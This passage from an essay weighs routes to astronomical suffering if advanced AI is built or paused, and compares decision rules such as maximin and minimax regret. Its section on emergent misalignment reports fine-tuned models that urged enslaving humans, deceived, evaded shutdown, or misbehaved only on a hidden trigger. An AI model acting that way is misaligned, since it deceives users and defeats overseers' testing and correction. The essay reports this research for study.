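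DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use such safeguards by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because early systems or their owners might make hasty commitments that rule the safeguards out. The evidence for this route comes from game theory and human wars, and no experiment has tested the whole chain. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these safeguards, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

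The hardest step to believe is that two systems capable of winning control of whole planets would both fail to adopt a safeguard that benefits them both. They would also need to be able to make binding commitments, and at least one would need to care about suffering enough for the threat to work. An AI's concern for suffering can therefore be dangerous. Sotala and Gloor warn that if developers gave an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, rival systems would have a reason to create suffering to coerce it.

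### Almost the right goals

Most goals an AI could have involve neither causing nor preventing suffering, so an AI with a badly wrong goal probably wouldn't try to cause any. The danger may be greater if developers almost succeed in giving an AI the right goal. An AI that has learned in detail what people value could end up pursuing the exact opposite, as the system with the mistyped sign did. DiGiovanni calls this a *near miss*.

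The first step of the mistyped-sign story has happened in a real training run, without causing harm, but nobody has seen any of the later steps. In 2019, according to DiGiovanni's guide, OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model maximise such text.

A system that did the exact opposite of what its developers wanted would probably be noticed quickly, unless it was clever enough to hide its goal. A smaller error might be harder to detect. Sotala and Gloor discuss *flawed realization*, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but makes one disastrous mistake. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned its values from history might likewise treat some forgotten moral objection as more important than relieving pain. It might also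 care about conscious minds but misunderstand happiness, and fill the universe with miserable minds. Such a system could satisfy its testers for years because it would behave well in every situation they thought to check.

For this reason, DiGiovanni doubts that research on aligning AI with human values reliably reduces s-risks. Some progress could turn an AI that would have ignored suffering into one that almost understands it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has suggested never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal could not make it pursue anything worse than death. This would be difficult with language models, which learn from human writing what people love and dread.

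If the near miss counts as a possible outcome, it may well be the worst outcome of building advanced AI. An AI that tries to cause suffering would presumably cause more of it with the same resources than an AI that causes it by accident. The digital-worker and indifferent-AI scenarios would then not affect the choice under maximin, even if they are far more probable.

### Malice that nobody programmed

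Recent experiments suggest that a model can become malicious without a reversed sign. Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues, whose work appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, further trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code without telling the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

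In one variation of the experiment, the training examples showed a user requesting insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader misalignment didn't appear. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it, and the bad intention implied by the original examples seems to matter. In another variation, the models learned to write insecure code only after a certain trigger. They then behaved badly on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it could have missed the problem.

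Other researchers have produced the effect with much less alarming material:

| What the model learned | Model | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| To write insecure code without disclosing it | Several, including GPT-4o | Misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases |
| To cheat on small, harmless tasks, from over 1,000 examples | GPT-4.1 | Fantasies of dictatorship, advice to poison a husband, evading shutdown |
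| To express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and the like | GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers in 15.9% of cases on average |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains these results through *personas*, which are sets of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. In human writing, a person who secretly sabotages someone's code is usually unpleasant in other ways too. Training that strengthens one of these traits may therefore strengthen the others.

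The Center on Long-Term Risk is particularly interested in spite, sadism and the desire to punish, because a powerful AI with these traits could be much worse than an indifferent one. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes experiments on whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. At the time, the Center had not yet published the results.

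These experiments show that developers can produce a malicious character by accident, which makes the near miss more credible than it was in 2019, but they don't show that a model would keep that character and act on it for years. The misaligned models were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. Their worst answers were mostly about domination and harm to particular people, which falls short of a settled aim of creating as much suffering as possible.

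Researchers have also found a partial remedy, *inoculation prompting*. During training they add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, which makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. The model misbehaves much less once the instruction is removed after training. But in 2026 Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that prompts similar to the instruction can still bring the behaviour back, and proposed a modified method to prevent this. The Center concedes that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely".

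### People who want others to suffer

The last route requires an AI that does exactly what its owner asks and an owner who enjoys cruelty. DiGiovanni reports that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation. According to the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors*, people with such traits appear more likely than average to gain power in government and industry. Such a person might use advanced AI to make a dictatorship permanent and then torment enemies for as long as technology could keep them alive.

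Besides sadism, Baumann lists hatred between groups and the desire for revenge as motives the ruler could have. DiGiovanni adds that people commonly think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to reform them or deter others, and that such feelings have lasted throughout history.

Cruelty could also spread without a dictator. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the creators of the first superhuman AI instruct it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one in a million people used this freedom to torture others, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 people doing so, each with their own planet or galaxy.

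The evidence about motives is better for this route than for any other, since cruel people have often held power and used it to hurt others. The scale is doubtful. Past tyrants mostly tormented existing people whom they feared, hated or wanted to exploit. To cause astronomical suffering, a ruler would probably have to create enormous numbers of beings to torment, and keep doing so long after every real enemy was gone. A sadist might want that, but a ruler who wanted revenge or to stay in power wouldn't obviously need it.

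### How likely are these outcomes?

Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks about as probable as extinction, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. Neither gives a number, and neither do Baumann or Althaus and Gloor. The two judgments differ partly because Sotala and Gloor include futures in which only a small fraction of an enormous population suffers, while DiGiovanni is writing about the worst cases, which are the ones that maximin compares.

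There is good reason to expect the worst cases to be improbable in general, because many people try to make the future better and very few try to fill it with suffering. A terrible outcome therefore usually requires something to go wrong in a particular way. DiGiovanni also mentions the lack of direct evidence for s-risks.

Althaus and Gloor reply that people underestimate how quickly small chances add up across many routes. This is correct, but five routes together can be at most five times as probable as the most likely one. If each had a chance of 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be no more than 1 in 200. Adding more routes makes a large difference only if there are very many, or if one is already fairly likely.

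Some of the routes also share the assumption that computer programs can suffer. If programs can't suffer, neither the digital workers nor the indifferent AI's subroutines are a route to mass suffering, and the remaining routes lose most of their possible victims. An AI or ruler that wanted to cause suffering would then have to use people and animals, which need food, space and time to grow.

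## Which routes to mass suffering are credible if AI is paused?

Pausing could lead to mass suffering because somebody builds advanced AI anyway, or because something goes badly wrong in a world without it. How credible these dangers are depends on the kind of pause, and people use the word for at least four different things:

1. a temporary halt, after which everyone resumes building;
2. a permanent ban;
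3. a halt that some developers evade;
4. a halt by one country alone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a long but temporary halt. People could still use narrow AI systems in fields such as biology and medicine, and an international project might slowly develop more advanced ones. The halt could end once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but might also be too short. The Sanders and Casar bill would lead to a halt by only one country unless others followed.

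A temporary pause can become indefinite. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, notes that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty with no end date. Germany meant its 2011 nuclear energy moratorium to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. An AI pause might also become indefinite, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an open-ended legal restriction that delays advanced AI by more than ten years.

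### If somebody builds AI later

An option's *suffering tail* is the set of its possible outcomes that involve astronomical suffering. The decision tree below shows where each kind of pause could lead.

- Build now: building's suffering tail
- Pause
  - Temporary halt, then building: building's tail, later
  - Permanent ban
    - It holds forever: only the dangers of a world without advanced AI
    - It breaks down, or a later government repeals it: building's tail, later
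  - Halt that some developers evade
    - The authorities stop them: the same as a halt that everyone obeys
    - They succeed: building's tail, with rule-breakers in charge
  - Halt by one country alone
    - Other countries join: a temporary halt or a permanent ban
    - Other countries build: building's tail, with those countries in charge

Every branch on which somebody eventually builds advanced AI inherits building's suffering tail, though the tail may be larger or smaller than it would have been without the pause. Let *h* be the chance that building now leads to hell, *p* the chance that somebody builds advanced AI despite the pause or after it, and *k* the factor by which the pause changes the danger of building. If *s* is the chance of reaching hell without advanced AI, then

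Pr(hell | pausing) = *p* × *k* × *h* + *s*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* is 80% and *s* is zero. If safety work halves the danger of building, the chance of hell from pausing is 0.4*h*. If delay instead makes building 50% more dangerous, the chance is 1.2*h*, and pausing is the riskier option. Under maximin, these differences matter only if they move an outcome across the cutoff. As long as hell remains above the cutoff in at least one branch, it counts as a possible outcome of pausing.

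Safety work is the main reason to expect *k* to be below 1. A pause would give researchers longer to test for reversed goals and society longer to find out whether programs can suffer. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 experts, includes a scenario in which people hastily create a million computer minds, realise what they have done and stop, so that the number of minds doesn't reach a billion for hundreds of years. But safety work could also make near misses more likely, as DiGiovanni worried.

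The main reason to expect *k* to be above 1 is a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers can suddenly use when a pause ends. According to Barnett, the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If that trend continued, the same money would buy 10 to 32 times as much computation after a ten-year pause. AI might then improve so quickly that developers had less time to notice a mistake than if they had never paused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict both computing power and research into better algorithms, because AI could still improve through one if governments limited only the other. Restricting both would make an overhang smaller but the pause more intrusive.

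### Can delay make failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, give a more general argument that postponing a failure can be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a broken ankle into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

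1. A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe.

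An optimist might argue that failure isn't certain because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that preventing every disaster takes much more precision than causing one. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a brief lapse could be enough for a disaster, and a later lapse would involve a more powerful system.

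Another reply is that people can limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers accept that this sometimes works, but warn that it may also make the timing of a failure less predictable. Suppose the units of damage equal the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average year is still 10, but the average damage is 125 units.

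A critic can also object that the first failure isn't all that matters. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it means the first successful attack will be larger, but we should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure that the later disasters are unavoidable, because a superintelligent system might ignore humanity. This answers the objection but weakens their case. If the largest disasters are uncertain, safety measures might prevent them, and the argument then depends on how likely that is.

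Cappelen and colleagues were not writing about pauses, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that they had overlooked halting AI development, which some of the best-known AI safety campaigners want most. A climber who stops at four feet can't fall from forty, so the argument gives no reason to oppose a permanent ban that holds. The philosophers mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence.

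A temporary halt differs from a permanent one because AI development resumes. If the halt only delays development, AI will be just as powerful when it first fails. If cheaper computers or better safeguards let developers go further before the first failure, AI will be more powerful when it fails. This is a good reason to worry about a pause that stops training but lets chipmaking continue. It is a weaker objection to a pause that gives researchers time to solve the problem, unless they are certain to fail.

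### Enforcement that turns into oppression

Some proposed routes to mass suffering begin with the pause itself. In one, governments enforce it so harshly that they create a lasting tyranny.

Barnett argues that a ban becomes harder to enforce every year. Training a human-level AI system might eventually take only about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. If a ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further. Governments would then have to watch small groups with ordinary computers and stop researchers from sharing ideas. They would also have to restrain other governments, which would be strongly tempted to break the ban to get rich. Countries haven't managed to close tax havens, even though running one is much less profitable than breaking the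 ban would be.

Barnett concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, but admits uncertainty. Bostrom has imagined one in which every citizen wears a tag around the neck that sends video and sound to monitoring stations. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expresses hope that restrictions on research could do negligible harm outside AI. That is more plausible for a five-year pause than for a century-long one.

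A police state would cause astronomical suffering only if it lasted and its rulers were cruel or indifferent to cruelty. An example from MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, shows how the possibility of such rulers can change a decision. A strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction from biological weapons this century from 1% to zero, but would make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. They think the world should refuse, since a 99% chance of the full value is better than a certainty of 95% of it. Under maximin, it should accept, because extinction is worse than losing 5%, unless the government might be taken over by a dictator who wanted to make the world as bad as possible.

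The weakest step is the scale of the suffering. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* names two things that could make a regime permanent: an advanced AI that enforces its laws, and settling star systems that nobody else can conquer. A successful ban would remove the first and probably delay the second. Without them, a world dictator could torment about 8 billion people, far fewer than the number of land animals people already kill for meat each year. The torment might be much worse than anything on a farm, but it would have to last an extremely long time to become astronomical.

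A more credible route is that the regime breaks its own ban. It would control the remaining chips and could force researchers to work for it. Forethought describes a dictator who secures power for 10 years, uses them to gain another 20, and develops advanced AI within that time. The resulting suffering could reach astronomical scale, but only because the dictator builds the AI that the ban was supposed to prevent.

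### Developers who carry on

A pause might also leave advanced AI to less careful developers. If the most responsible companies stop, a secret laboratory or another country could continue and take the lead. Its system could then cause mass suffering in any of the ways that advanced AI might.

Developers who carry on during a pause could cause suffering on a vast scale if they built advanced AI, but it is less certain that they would succeed. Those working in secret would have trouble getting chips and staff, though a large country that had never agreed to stop would not. It is also unclear whether careless developers are more likely than careful ones to cause *suffering*, as opposed to extinction. They would be more likely to miss a reversed goal, but less likely to give an AI the detailed understanding of human values that many near misses require. The danger is clearest if a cruel government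 takes the lead in AI development.

More developers could also mean more conflict between their systems. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the EA Forum, one participant worried that a pause would let more groups catch up and build data centres. Several would then be ready to train the most advanced systems when the pause ended, and those systems might threaten one another. A supporter of a moratorium answered that a proper pause would make such research as taboo as eugenics is now, and would end only with global consent. When the critic asked what would happen if a country left the agreement, the supporter replied that the superpowers could deal with it as long as they supported the agreement themselves.

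The supporter may be right about a small country, but a superpower could leave too, and governments can only attempt a proper pause.

### Farms and wild animals in space

Even without advanced AI, people might spread suffering beyond Earth by taking animal farming with them or by filling other planets with wildlife, much of which might live short and painful lives. The philosopher Phil Torres has also warned that space colonies would fight constant wars. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that planners should take s-risks into account but calls his prediction of constant war unpersuasive. It warns that such fears could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

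The weakest step is the expansion into space. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that people would need at least a century to build a colony on Mars that could feed a million settlers. If the settlers ate meat at the average rate on Earth, they would kill about 9 million land animals a year. Killing a thousand times as many land animals as people do now would take 8 million such colonies. The settlers would also have a strong reason not to farm animals, because animals eat more food than they provide.

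A permanent ban would leave plenty of time, however. According to Barnett, MacAskill has suggested that a pause for reflection should perhaps last a million years. A population that grew by only 0.1% a year would be a thousand times larger after about 7,000 years, if it had somewhere to live. Under many proposals, people would also keep narrow AI systems that could help with spacecraft and farming. This route is therefore the most credible way to reach astronomical scale without advanced AI, but it would be slow, and people would have to remain indifferent to animals for thousands of years despite many chances to change their minds.

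### Simulated brains

A ban on AI might not stop people from simulating human or animal brains on computers. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* considered such simulations more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience, with median estimates of 88% and 70%. But they thought the first computer mind was more likely to be a machine-learning system (median estimate 50%) than a brain simulation (15%).

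Once somebody had a working simulation, copying it would be easy, so astronomical numbers would be far easier to reach with simulations than with settlers and livestock. If simulating one human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, as the survey assumes, simulating a trillion would take 10²⁷.

But this probably wouldn't count as a world without advanced AI. A simulated human brain should be able to do whatever a human brain can, so a ban on AI with human-level abilities might well cover it. Limits on computing power would also restrict such simulations. The route is credible mainly under a pause that bans certain training methods but lets people build enormous computers for other purposes.

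### War and collapse

Advanced AI might prevent wars and pandemics, so a pause could allow a catastrophe that building it would have prevented. A pause could also cause a catastrophe itself. Barnett suggests that creating a world government to enforce a ban might require war with countries that refused to join.

It is far from certain that building AI would make war less likely. Rival countries might fight to stop each other from taking the lead, long before either had a system that could keep the peace. Even if AI would have prevented the war, the weakest step in the argument is again the scale of the suffering. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could cause terrible suffering, but it would also leave fewer people to suffer and destroy much of the industry needed to create more victims.

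Wild animals might outlive humanity. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill considered a disaster that killed humans and most other mammals. He thought that if no species capable of technology ever evolved again, all life on Earth would end within about a billion years. Animals have existed for more than half a billion years, so at the same rate, future animal suffering would be about twice the total so far. That is enormous, but hardly "far beyond all that has occurred on Earth".

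A collapse could still influence what the survivors built later. Another participant thought a global pandemic might destroy liberal democracies or make people more committed to cooperation, and guessed that its effect on future values would be roughly neutral. If the survivors rebuilt a crueller society and then developed advanced AI, the suffering could become astronomical, but this would be another case of building AI later.

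### Are human-controlled futures any safer?

Many advocates of a pause want time to make sure that humans stay in control of AI. Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, objects that human control does not guarantee a good outcome, because people have often treated the powerless badly and competition could lead to cruelty whoever is in charge. He considers preventing horrors under human control about as urgent as preventing them under AI control. He cites Brian Tomasik, another writer on reducing suffering, who gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than AI outside human control.

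Vinding doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but doubts that any realistic pause would clearly be beneficial. He thinks there are better ways to reduce future suffering, such as research on the worst ways AI could fail.

Participants in the EA Forum symposium disagreed about this essay. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, had argued that the welfare of future beings should take priority over preventing extinction, because there could be so many more of them. A supporter of a moratorium replied that a halt would serve both aims, since it would prevent AI from causing astronomical suffering and leave time to deal with dangers such as factory farming in space. When a participant cited Vinding's doubts, the supporter objected that Vinding hadn't justified treating the two dangers as equally urgent. Superintelligent AI would be much more powerful than humanity, so it could cause suffering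 on a much larger scale.

That reply is strong if it compares AI with people who don't have it, because none of the routes above reaches astronomical scale quickly unless somebody builds advanced AI or something very like it. But Tomasik's estimate compares two futures that both contain advanced AI, one in which people control it and one in which they don't. A cruel or indifferent government with such a system could do as much harm as the system could do by itself. Vinding's objection is therefore weak against a permanent ban that holds, but much stronger against a temporary halt meant to keep AI under human control.

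How much suffering an uncontrolled AI would cause also depends on whether it would create minds that can suffer. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium, told the symposium that he expected an AI that took over to be neither sentient nor conscious. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance of many conscious AIs after a takeover. If Colbourn is right, an uncontrolled AI might kill everyone but create few new minds that suffer, and the case for a moratorium would rest more on preventing extinction than on preventing suffering.

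## Do dangers shared by both options cancel, and which worst case is then worse?

The most credible routes from a pause to astronomical suffering involve somebody building advanced AI later, so building and pausing share many of their dangers. One might therefore ignore the shared dangers and compare only the rest, as people do in ordinary choices. Someone choosing between two flights ignores the chance of a burst pipe at home, which would be equally bad whichever flight they took.

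### Arguments from mere possibility

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2004), a paper on nanotechnology, proposed two tests for deciding when a danger can be disregarded. Critics feared self-replicating machines that might replace humanity, enthusiasts expected devices that would destroy cancer cells, and nobody knew whether either was feasible. Each side noticed the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own.

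Both sides relied on what Hansson calls *mere possibility arguments*. The negative version goes like this:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore, A should not happen.

In the positive version, B is something good, and the conclusion is that A should happen.

Some of these arguments are sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. Although there is no reason to think it is, he should put it down, because he gives up nothing important by doing so. Now suppose someone argues for stopping research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because the devices could prove toxic after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, because the devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

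People can make endless arguments like this, since almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war. If we have no reason to find the war more credible under one option than another, Hansson treats it as background uncertainty and leaves it out of most decisions. He has two ways to identify arguments that should not count.

Under the *test of alternative effects*, an argument against an action based on a feared effect fails if the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and matters at least as much. For example, someone might oppose insect-sized flying robots because armies could attack with them. A defender could answer that armies could equally use them to gather intelligence, which might prevent wars. The critic could then object that terrorists could use the robots, and the defender could reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find.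 Hansson doesn't settle this dispute, but he thinks the test is useful because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

To apply the *test of alternative causes*, we ask whether an equally bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. For example, some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. This is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular, because any useful new technology could do the same, including any that would be funded in its place.

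Hansson says that if the good and bad effects are equally important, the argument against the action fails the test and loses its force, but this doesn't show that the action should go ahead.

### Do the tests rely on probabilities?

Both tests require a judgment that one outcome is "not less plausible" than another, which sounds like a judgment about probability. Hansson anticipates the objection that this reintroduces probabilities "through the backdoor" and rejects it. The condition holds if the one outcome is at least as plausible as the other, but also if we can't tell which is more plausible. Someone with no information about likelihood can therefore use the tests. The condition is meant to stop people from arguing about mere possibilities when they have evidence that one outcome is more likely.

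This is a good answer to the charge that the tests require numbers. But a chooser who refuses to cross out a danger because it is more plausible under building than under pausing is deciding by comparing plausibility, and many such comparisons together can amount to a set of rough probabilities. The default also has the odd result that the less we know about two dangers, the more readily they cancel, because they are harder to tell apart.

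Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop a related idea for people who care about all the consequences of their actions. They explore ways of using imprecise probabilities to set aside consequences about which a person is clueless. Hansson's tests require less but are cruder. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls arguments of this kind "weak and preliminary", because a fuller comparison of the options will make them obsolete.

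### Testing a malicious AI and a lasting tyranny

One argument against building advanced AI is that a near miss could produce a system that tries to cause suffering. An advocate of building might apply the test of alternative effects and answer that a system with the right goals could prevent just as much suffering. Such a system is surely no less plausible than a malicious one, since developers are trying to produce it. But it can prevent astronomical suffering only if something else would have caused it, and the most credible cause is somebody else's AI. The advocate could instead point to the vast happiness a system with the right goals could create. Whether that matters as much depends on whether happiness can make up for torture. People dispute this, so the argument against building passes the test only on some moral views.

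The result of the test of alternative causes depends on the kind of pause. A permanent ban that holds would prevent the near miss, so the argument against building succeeds. After a temporary halt, people could build a similar system and make a similar mistake, so the argument succeeds only if there is reason to think that the delay would make the mistake less plausible. Safety research might make it less plausible, but a sudden surge of computing power after the halt might make it more plausible. If nobody can tell which effect would be stronger, the argument fails.

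One argument against pausing is that enforcement could grow into a cruel and lasting tyranny. This argument does badly on the test of alternative causes, because a tyranny at least as bad is no less plausible if people build. A ruler with advanced AI could watch everyone, stay in power longer and perhaps create new victims. But advocates of pausing can't always use tyranny as an argument against building. If one country pauses and authoritarian governments keep building, a tyrant with advanced AI may be just as plausible as if that country had kept building too.

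Some opponents of a pause already argue in a similar way. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the EA Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880 and questions whether AI's risks are unique. If other technologies were just as dangerous, the danger would be a poor reason to single out AI. But electricity is a less plausible cause of astronomical suffering than AI, so anyone who treats such suffering as a background risk would have to name another technology that could cause it just as plausibly.

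Hansson also gives some signs that unknown consequences deserve serious attention: a technology is new, its effects have no clear limits in space or time, or it interferes with a complex system in balance. Advanced AI clearly shows the first two. A worldwide ban enforced for centuries would also be new, so these signs count against both options, though probably more heavily against building.

### Why maximin cannot cancel shared dangers

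Hansson's tests remove arguments from a debate, whereas a decision rule has to rank options. Suppose there are three possible states of the world. In s1, a cruel group will obtain advanced AI and create a hell whatever anyone else decides. In s2, advanced AI would cause a serious disaster, and in s3 it would go well. The numbers are invented:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building** | −100 | −10 | +10 |
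| **Pausing** | −100 | −2 | +1 |

Each option has a minimum of −100, so they tie under maximin. If we leave out s1, the minimums are −10 for building and −2 for pausing, and maximin favours pausing. But we can't leave out s1 under maximin, because the rule compares the worst outcome of each option, and a hell that would happen anyway is still the worst outcome of both. Someone who followed maximin and believed that one hell was unavoidable would have to rank every option equally, including options unrelated to AI.

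Cancelling the shared hell requires a further principle. Maskin states one, *independence of non-discriminating states*, under which adding states where all the options are equally good doesn't change the choice. Maximin violates this principle. Leximin satisfies it, and so does the protective criterion, under which the chooser sets such states aside before comparing minimums. Leximin and the protective criterion both favour pausing here.

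*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, also obeys the principle when there are two options, but it leads to a different choice. The regret of an option in a state is the difference between its value there and the value of the best available option:

regret(*a*, *s*) = max { u(*b*, *s*) : *b* is an available option } − u(*a*, *s*)

The chooser finds each option's largest regret and takes the option for which it is smallest.

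| | s1 | s2 | s3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Building** | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Pausing** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The shared hell adds nothing to either option's regret, because neither choice would have avoided it. The maximum regret is then 8 for building, if it leads to an avoidable disaster, and 9 for pausing, if it gives up the benefits of AI. Minimax regret therefore favours building.

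Maskin also discusses a rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, under which the chooser takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. With a weight of 10% on the best outcome, building is worth −89 and pausing −89.9. Without s1, they are worth −8 and −1.7. The four rules compare as follows:

| Rule | With the shared hell | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Tie | Pausing |
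| Leximin | Pausing | Pausing |
| Minimax regret | Building | Building |
| Hurwicz, 10% on the best outcome | Building | Pausing |

Even people who agree that the shared hell should cancel can therefore disagree about what to do. Leximin and minimax regret both cancel it, but minimax regret also counts a missed benefit as a loss. If AI's benefits in s3 were worth +8 instead of +10, pausing's largest regret would fall to 7 and minimax regret would favour pausing. The choice would therefore depend on exactly how good those benefits are, which followers of maximin hoped they wouldn't need to know.

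### What regret costs

Another problem with minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, lists this among the rule's faults. Suppose we add a permanent ban to the example, with values of −100, 0 and −5 in the three states. The best available value in s2 is now 0, so building's largest regret rises from 8 to 10. Pausing's stays at 9, and the ban's is 15. The ban ranks last, but adding it moves pausing ahead of building.

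Minimax regret can also favour one option over another when both have the same possible values. Suppose building yields −100, −50 and 0 in three states, and pausing yields −50, 0 and −100. Building's largest regret is 50 and pausing's is 100, so the rule favours building. It would still favour building if every value for pausing were one point higher. *Better difference-making views*, another forum essay, raises the same objection to a related rule, under which people are especially averse to making things worse than if they had done nothing.

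Gustafsson proves that any rule for such choices has some drawback. Suppose one option is worth 2 and 1 in two states, and another is worth 1 and 2. If we know nothing about which state is likelier, the options seem equally good. If splitting a state makes no difference, they are still equally good when we split the second state into two copies, which gives (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). But (1, 2, 2) is also as good as (2, 2, 1), because they differ only in swapping the values of the first and third states. It follows that (2, 1, 1) is as good as (2, 2, 1), although the latter is better in one state and worse in none. To avoid this, we have to let the ranking of two options depend on how states are split or on what other options are available, give up symmetry or transitivity, or accept that an option can be better in some state and worse in none without being better overall. Maximin accepts the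 last of these.

Minimax regret cancels a hell only if it happens in the *same state* under both options. In the earlier example, building led to −100 if advanced AI would turn cruel, and pausing led to −100 if a pause would bring a lasting tyranny. These hells happen in different states, so they don't cancel. Because of them, building's largest regret is 98 and pausing's is 90, so minimax regret favours pausing. Under Hansson's test of alternative causes, the same two hells would cancel if neither was more plausible than the other.

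It can be hard to tell which case we are in. If programmers would make the same mistake now or in ten years, building and a temporary halt both lead to a near miss in the same state. If the mistake depends on who happens to be writing the code that day, then in some states only one of the options leads to a near miss.

### Which routes survive which cutoff?

If shared dangers don't cancel under maximin, its verdict depends on which outcomes pass the cutoff. The table below applies three cutoffs to the routes described in the last two sections:

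- *Permissive*: anything conceivable counts.
- *Middling*: every step needs a plausible mechanism, with some support from experiments, theory or history.
- *Strict*: an outcome doesn't count if it depends on unsettled assumptions about computer minds, or about how rulers or societies would behave over very long periods.

| Route to astronomical suffering | Permissive | Middling | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
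| **Building:** digital workers | Live | Live if programs can plausibly suffer | Out |
| **Building:** an indifferent AI | Live | Live if, in addition, pain is plausibly useful to it | Out |
| **Building:** threats between AI systems | Live | Live if both could plausibly fail to adopt safeguards | Out |
| **Building:** a near miss or malicious AI | Live | Live if the malice could plausibly last | Out |
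| **Building:** a cruel owner | Live | Live if the owner would plausibly keep creating victims | Out |
| **Pausing:** somebody builds AI later | Live | Live if one of the routes above is still open by then | Out |
| **Pausing:** tyranny without advanced AI | Live | Out, because the scale is too small | Out |
| **Pausing:** animals in space | Live | Live if a ban could plausibly last for thousands of years | Out |
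| **Pausing:** simulated brains | Live | Live if the pause allows them and they can plausibly suffer | Out |
| **Pausing:** war and collapse | Live | Out, because the scale is too small | Out |
| **Worst live outcome** | Hell under both | Hell under both, one or neither | Extinction |
| **Maximin favours** | Neither | Depends on which routes survive | Pausing, if it rules out extinction |

The permissive cutoff leads to the tie that started the whole problem.

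Under the middling cutoff, much depends on whether the pause lasts. Suppose the near miss still counts as possible. If the pause is a permanent ban that will plausibly hold, its worst outcome is probably the spread of farmed or wild animals through space. That would be terrible, but it would be slow and nobody would be trying to make it worse, so maximin favours the ban. If the pause is temporary, the near miss could also happen afterwards. The options then tie unless safety research prevents the near miss or makes its worst result milder.

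Other combinations favour building. A chooser might reject the near miss for lack of evidence but count the cruel owner as possible, since history has had many cruel rulers. If a halt by one country would leave advanced AI to such a ruler, and building would plausibly prevent him from getting it, maximin favours building.

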